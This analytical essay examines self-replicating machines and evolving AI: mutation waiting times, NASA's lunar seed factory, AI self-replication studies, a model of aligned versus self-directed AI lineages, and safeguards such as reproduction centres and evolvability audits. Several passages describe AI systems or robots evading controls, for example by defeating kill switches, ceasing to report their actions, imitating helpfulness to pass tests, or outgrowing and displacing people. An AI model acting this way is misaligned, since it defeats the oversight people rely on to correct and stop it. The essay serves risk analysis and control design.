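Random changes to the designs themselves may help a search escape assumptions that all the designers share. If the same language model writes every variant, a possibility it never proposes will be missing from every lineage, however many islands the population is divided into. Bird and Layzell's circuit came to use radio signals because the random changes did not depend on anyone's idea of what a wire was for.

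A search can include a few random edits without giving up many informed ones. Suppose a model never generates a certain kind of improvement, but one random edit in 100,000 produces it. If 5% of all edits are random, the improvement will appear about once in two million edits, and the search will make 5% fewer informed edits. This is worthwhile if the missing improvement is valuable and each test takes little time and material, but not if each test takes a year and a shipload of metal.

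Informed designers may choose to use random variation themselves. The program with which AlphaEvolve found its 48-step multiplication adds random noise at several points in its search to help exploration, according to comments in the code. The language model proposed adding the noise, and these additions survived because the program containing them scored well.

The engineers of the asteroid factories could do the same without allowing copying errors. They could generate random plans on a computer, test them in simulation and send out only the best one with a new checksum. Simulations would miss some effects of real metal and radiation, so the engineers might also need to build test machines, which would not need to copy themselves.

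## What competition with humans would require

The asteroid factories may compete with people even if engineers prevent copying errors, because identical machines can use up a shared resource by multiplying. Variation adds a different danger by letting machines adapt when people try to stop them, as insects adapt to pesticides. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) merges the two dangers by defining "runaway evolution" as uncontrolled population growth, although a population can grow without evolving.

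### Displacement by identical copies

Eiben and three co-authors later separated these dangers in *Robot Evolution*. Multiplication risk is the risk that robots reproduce until they exhaust the local space, energy or raw materials. They could do this without evolving, as a swarm of locusts does when it strips a region of its crops. Maladaptation risk depends on variation, because it arises when robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned work, such as pulling down houses to get the stones. Domination risk is the risk that robots become so much better than people at making decisions that they end up arranging people's lives, perhaps benevolently.

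Suppose people mine 10,000 tons of metal a year from a million-ton deposit, enough to last a century. A 100-ton factory lands on the deposit, and the number of factories doubles every year, each new one built entirely from the deposit's metal. After seven years there are 128 factories, which have used just over 1% of the deposit. They exhaust it before the end of the fourteenth year. The factories are all identical, and they affect people only by using metal that people would have mined.

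Displacement of this kind has three conditions:

- **Overlapping needs.** The machines must use something that people also need. Factories on a remote asteroid compete with nobody. Programs need processors and electricity rather than food, so they compete with people only indirectly, for instance when a data centre takes power or water that a town would otherwise use.
- **Independent reproduction.** The machines must be able to go on multiplying without human help. Otherwise people can stop them by withholding it.
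- **Faster growth.** The machines must take up the resource faster than people do. If the resource renews itself, as sunlight does, speed matters less than the ability to keep going when little is left. A fast-growing grass can lose to a slow one that survives on less nitrogen.

The human population grows by less than 1% a year, so machines that could each copy themselves in a year without help would easily multiply faster. The second condition is therefore much harder to meet than the third.

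Unlike most competitors in nature, people can also plan a counterattack. Suppose a million identical machines would double in number every month if left alone, but people find a weapon that destroys 60% of them each month. The population then shrinks by 20% a month and dies out in about five years. But if one machine has a heritable difference that halves these losses, its descendants increase by 40% a month and number a million in about three and a half years, before the others have died out. People then need a new weapon, as farmers need a new pesticide when the old one has left only resistant insects.

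### How long random improvement takes

The danger from variation depends on how quickly useful variants appear. Suppose a population stays at N machines, and each new copy has a probability U of carrying a helpful mutation. About NU helpful mutations then arise in each generation. Most of them vanish, because the first machine to carry one may break down before it leaves any copies. If the mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, so that they leave 1 + s copies for every copy that other machines leave, it escapes this early loss with a probability of about 2s. The average wait for a successful improvement is therefore

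T ≈ 1/(2NUs) generations

The table uses illustrative values of one helpful mutation in a million copies (U = 10⁻⁶) and an advantage of 5% (s = 0.05).

| Population | Wait in generations | Time to make a copy | Wait in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 factories | 10,000 | 1 year | 10,000 years |
| 100 million programs | 0.1 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

Engineers who redesigned the factories every month would produce 120,000 revisions in the 10,000 years it would take for one useful mutation to appear. If only one revision in a hundred were as good as that mutation, the engineers would still make 1,200 improvements in that time. They could also send each improvement to every factory at once, whereas a mutation has to spread by reproduction.

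The programs, by contrast, produce about 7,300 successful mutations for each monthly redesign. However, a mutation with a 5% advantage takes about 380 generations, or 16 days, to spread from one program to half of the population. During that time, thousands of other improvements arise in separate lines. Unless programs exchange code, those lines compete and most of the improvements are lost. A redesign can combine many changes in a single program, so one good redesign may be worth many small mutations.

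The formula assumes a constant population. If the factories double every year and none breaks down, they have made a million copies after 20 years, so a helpful mutation has probably occurred by then. But with a 5% advantage, its carriers need about 280 more generations to become half the population. No asteroid has enough metal for 280 doublings, so the factories would run out while nearly all of them still lacked the mutation. Random variation therefore makes little difference during a rapid expansion. It matters more afterwards, when the population has stopped growing or people have begun to attack it.

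An attack may also give resistant copies a far greater advantage than 5%. If one copy in a million has a mutation that defeats a particular weapon, 100 million programs produce about 100 resistant copies every generation, and some will probably exist before anyone uses the weapon. The chance that even one of a thousand new factories is resistant is about one in a thousand. People would therefore do best to act while the population is small and to use several unrelated weapons at once. A reliable checksum would also help by making U many orders of magnitude smaller.

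### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known plan for a physical self-replicator came from NASA. In 1979 a workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, its members estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, but that the same machinery would take less than 20 if it could also copy itself. The estimate assumed that the factories would be identical, so all of the gain came from their growing number.

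NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory, developed in a 1980 summer study, that would land on the Moon, mine the local soil and build copies of itself. The plan allowed one year for each replication. Later factories did not have to match the first, because engineers on Earth could improve, reorganise or enlarge them by remote control. People would thus have directed the variation and decided which designs to build.

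The study's main technical problem was "closure", a factory's ability to supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs. To demonstrate full closure, the engineers would have had to list every part in the factory, down to the screws and springs, and show that the factory could make enough of each within the year. They argued that this was plausible and proposed a method of finding and removing the gaps one by one. *Are self replicating machines feasible* also treats closure as the most critical issue. It points out that a factory must make both its parts and the tools that make them, and extends the requirement to energy and information.

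Growth is limited if factories can't make even a small share of their own parts. Suppose each 100-ton factory can make all but four tons of its successor, and the other four tons, perhaps computer chips and precision bearings, come from Earth. Ten doublings from a single factory would require about 4,000 tons of imports, and twenty would require more than four million. Whoever supplies these parts could stop the growth at any time, so the factories would fail the condition of independent reproduction even though they made 96% of their own mass.

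Von Neumann had already noticed that the difficulty of self-replication depends on which parts a machine gets from elsewhere. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The team's plan therefore began with simple assembly and moved towards harder manufacture. In the first stage, a computer with mechanical arms would put together another computer and set of arms from ready-made circuit boards and joints. In the second, it would start from chips, motors and gears. In the third, it would build the machines that make such parts.

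Freitas (1981), who took part in the study, wrote that it was feasible to design such a factory with existing automation technology. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in 1979 that development might take a decade or so. NASA's next leaders did not fund the plan, so nobody tested these estimates.

### What machines can copy now

In 2005 a robot made of cube-shaped modules built a replica of itself. *Robot Evolution* notes that these robots could not evolve, because they had no genetic description and every replica was identical. They also needed a supply of finished modules, so they were close to the first stage of NASA's plan. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet found a way for machines to replicate the motors, gears and microelectronics inside such modules.

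In 2021, *Robot Evolution* reported that no 3D printer could yet make a complete working robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. The magnetic-bar robots of 2025 still depend on ready-made bars. A modern chip factory is one of the most complicated plants in the world and relies on suppliers in many countries, so a machine that made its own processors would have to reproduce a large part of modern industry. *Robot Evolution* nevertheless expected robots to reproduce and evolve at least partly autonomously within a decade, though they could still rely on components made elsewhere.

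Software is much easier to copy. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. Evolution requires more than copying, however. Müller and colleagues do not attribute such copying to evolution, and nobody appears to have documented a line of AI systems that spreads outside human control and passes on differences affecting its spread. Even such a line would need people to generate its electricity and build its computers.

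### A model of humans and AI evolving together

Butler hoped that machines would treat people kindly because they would need human help. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when selection would produce that result. In their model, the AI systems in a lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable the whole lineage. Each system either devotes some of its resources to serving people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or devotes all of them to copying itself, which they call self-directed. People can restore systems after a failure, and may prefer those that have helped them.

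The next table shows how this preference can make helping people worthwhile. Failures occur in one generation in 20, and a system that helps people makes 10% fewer copies. People restore every aligned system and no self-directed one, and the systems cannot restore themselves.

| Lineage | Copies per system, normal generation | Copies per system, after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
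| All self-directed | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half aligned | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| All aligned | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.75 |

The last column is a geometric mean, like Harris's lineage exponent, because growth compounds across generations. The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which ends it. The half-aligned lineage does best because it is partly protected against failure and gives up only half as much growth for that protection as the wholly aligned lineage.

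More generally, let p be the probability of a failure in each generation and c the share of its copies that an aligned system gives up. People restore aligned systems with probability a and self-directed ones with probability 1 − a, where a is more than a half. Let k be the lineage's own capacity to restore its systems, divided by people's capacity. If people offer no reward except restoration, selection favours an aligned share of

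f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + k)/(2a − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, perfect human judgement and no self-restoration give an aligned share of 20%. The share falls to zero if people's accuracy drops below about 86%, or if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make machines helpful. People also have to know which machines have helped them, and act on it.

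Both supports can weaken. If a lineage can gain more protection by improving its own repairs than by helping people, selection favours the repairs and the help disappears. Even without better repairs, a growing number of AI systems may have to share a fixed amount of human assistance, which makes each system's share less valuable. Judging AI systems also takes effort, and people who make no effort may enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao show that selection among humans can then eliminate the careful judges, but this result depends on treating careful judgement as a heritable human trait. A government could instead pay inspectors out of taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions.

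### Whether some help is enough

Selection may favour some help for people, but not enough for them to survive. Suppose self-directed activity harms people as much as aligned activity benefits them, and the effect of AI grows without limit as AI systems come to outnumber people. People then need more than half of all AI activity to be aligned. If selection favours only 10% aligned activity, and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, people go extinct in the model.

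Feedback between the two populations makes the outcome sensitive to luck. A larger human population can restore more systems, which makes helping people more valuable. That help makes the human population grow further. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. In 52% of them, alignment took no more than ten human generations to pass the level that humans needed. In one run, five failures during the first human generation slowed the AI population long enough for alignment to pass that level. In another, only one failure occurred, and the human population declined towards zero.

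The model gives a different result if AI systems cannot restore themselves. When the human population falls, nobody can repair the systems after the next failure, so the AI population collapses and the pressure on people eases. The human population may shrink, but the AI population cannot drive it to zero, which supports the condition of independent reproduction.

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when people directly restrict the copying of systems that appear self-directed. In one example, the test is wrong 10% of the time. A system loses 10% of its copies if it genuinely helps, 15% if it imitates help well enough to pass the test, and 20% if it copies itself outside human control.

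| Copies lost by systems that fail the test | Behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 10% | Self-directed |
| 30% | Genuinely helpful |
| 90% | Imitating help |

A system loses less from a weak penalty than from helping. A severe penalty also harms helpful systems that the test misjudges, so imitation, which always passes the test, becomes the better strategy. In the model, making the test more accurate would therefore do more good than making the penalty harsher.

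Control also has to last. If helping people means a system makes 5% fewer copies per generation, and people stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems, the ratio of wholly helpful to wholly self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its former value in 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao equate to roughly one human generation.

None of this requires random mutation. The model starts with several kinds of behaviour and selection changes their proportions, so it does not matter whether copying errors or engineers produced the behaviours. Selection can be slow, although most of the theorems assume that the population reaches its eventual behaviour at once. In three simulated cases, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to that behaviour after control ended. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical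 conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities in them.

### A joint human-AI individual

Humans and machines might also combine instead of competing. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explores this possibility in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He starts from the major evolutionary transitions, such as the merger of two ancient microbes into the complex cell. In an "autogenic" transition, a lineage would produce the new partner itself, as humans have produced AI.

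Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems last for generations without reproducing, and affect human evolution by changing which human traits succeed. They do not form a new individual with humans, because the combination does not reproduce. In the second, AI lineages reproduce independently and form partnerships with people, as the microbes did. In the third, each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, along with what those systems had learned. A family's people and AI would then reproduce together, and selection could favour some combinations over others.

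The third route needs no copying errors in the AI, because what the system learns in one generation passes to the next. Parents already hand down devices and set up their children's accounts, but Rainey regards this only as a sign of how such inheritance might work. The tie between a family and its AI would have to be much firmer than it is now. If children can replace their parents' AI with a better one whenever they like, AI systems spread like other products, leaving few distinct lineages of family and AI together for selection to act on.

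Rainey thinks companies might provide another path. If a company's routines and decisions were stored in an AI system that could move to a new site and recruit staff there, the company would have something like offspring. Competition might then favour the combinations of company and AI that founded the most new companies, and those companies might prefer employees who followed the AI's directions.

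Joining with AI would not necessarily leave people in charge. In every known transition, the parts lost much of their independence. Of the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having made the AI would not protect them.

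A lineage that an organism produces internally can also remain harmful. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells. They now spread to others of its kind, live at their expense, and continue to evolve as separate populations. Rainey says his account is speculative, but these cases show that a lineage's origin does not determine whether it becomes a partner or a rival.

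### Keeping reproduction in one place

If independent reproduction is the hardest condition for a rival to meet, the simplest safeguard is to prevent it. *Robot Evolution* proposes that robots reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff could inspect each robot's description before building it and test the robot before releasing it. They could also count the robots, limit daily production and shut down the centre if something went wrong.

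This arrangement works against both kinds of danger, because a daily limit stops identical robots from multiplying too fast and inspection removes harmful variants. It also puts the off switch outside the robots, in a building they never enter, so a mutation in a robot cannot disable it. Eiben and colleagues warned in 2012 that evolution might find a way around a "kill switch". A switch inside each robot is especially vulnerable, because a robot with a broken switch would survive when people tried to shut the others down.

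The proposal would remove some of the appeal of evolving robots. In 2012 Eiben and colleagues imagined populations of robots that decided for themselves when and with whom to reproduce, perhaps while exploring another planet. A centre on Earth would be of little use to robots there, and people would find it harder to supervise a centre on the other planet.

*Robot Evolution* also considers how robots might evolve ways around the controls. They might find another way to reproduce, though the paper considers this very unlikely. As a further precaution, people could control the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs, much as chip suppliers could stop the lunar factories. Robots might also stop reporting what they do, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Or they might evolve big eyes and appealing movements that make people reluctant to switch them off.

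### Measuring evolvability

A reproduction centre suits robots because they need a place to be built. AI systems can run on any suitable computer, so regulators need some other way to decide which ones require control. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines an AI system together with its memory, tools and surroundings. It would cover five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
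- whether its instructions, memories, tools or other features persist in the copies;
- whether something changes those features, for instance by rewriting code or merging models;
- whether rewards, popularity, profit or the ability to avoid shutdown make some variants more common;
- whether the system can reach outside resources, such as websites, rented computers or robots.

The first four conditions are essentially Lewontin's, with replication listed separately, and the fifth concerns the chance of escape. The list sensibly covers both random and directed variation. By this test, a highly capable model that nobody lets copy or change itself could pose less evolutionary risk than a weaker one that copies and changes itself.

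Rana and Singh also propose that developers record the ancestry of each system's instructions, memories and added components. Before release, developers would have to show that the system could not acquire computers or install itself without approval, and that it shut down properly even in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developers could revoke. This resembles the signed plans for the asteroid factories, except that developers could withdraw approval from a design already in use.

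These are mostly rules about what a system may do, and they set no numerical threshold for how much evolvability is too much. The waiting-time formula suggests three quantities that a threshold could use: the number of copies, the rate of heritable changes that help a variant spread, and the size of the advantage those changes give. Regulators would struggle to estimate the last two, since nobody can list every useful change in advance. Copies are easier to count, at least among systems that developers register. Limiting their number would slow the growth of identical copies and leave fewer chances for a useful variant to arise.
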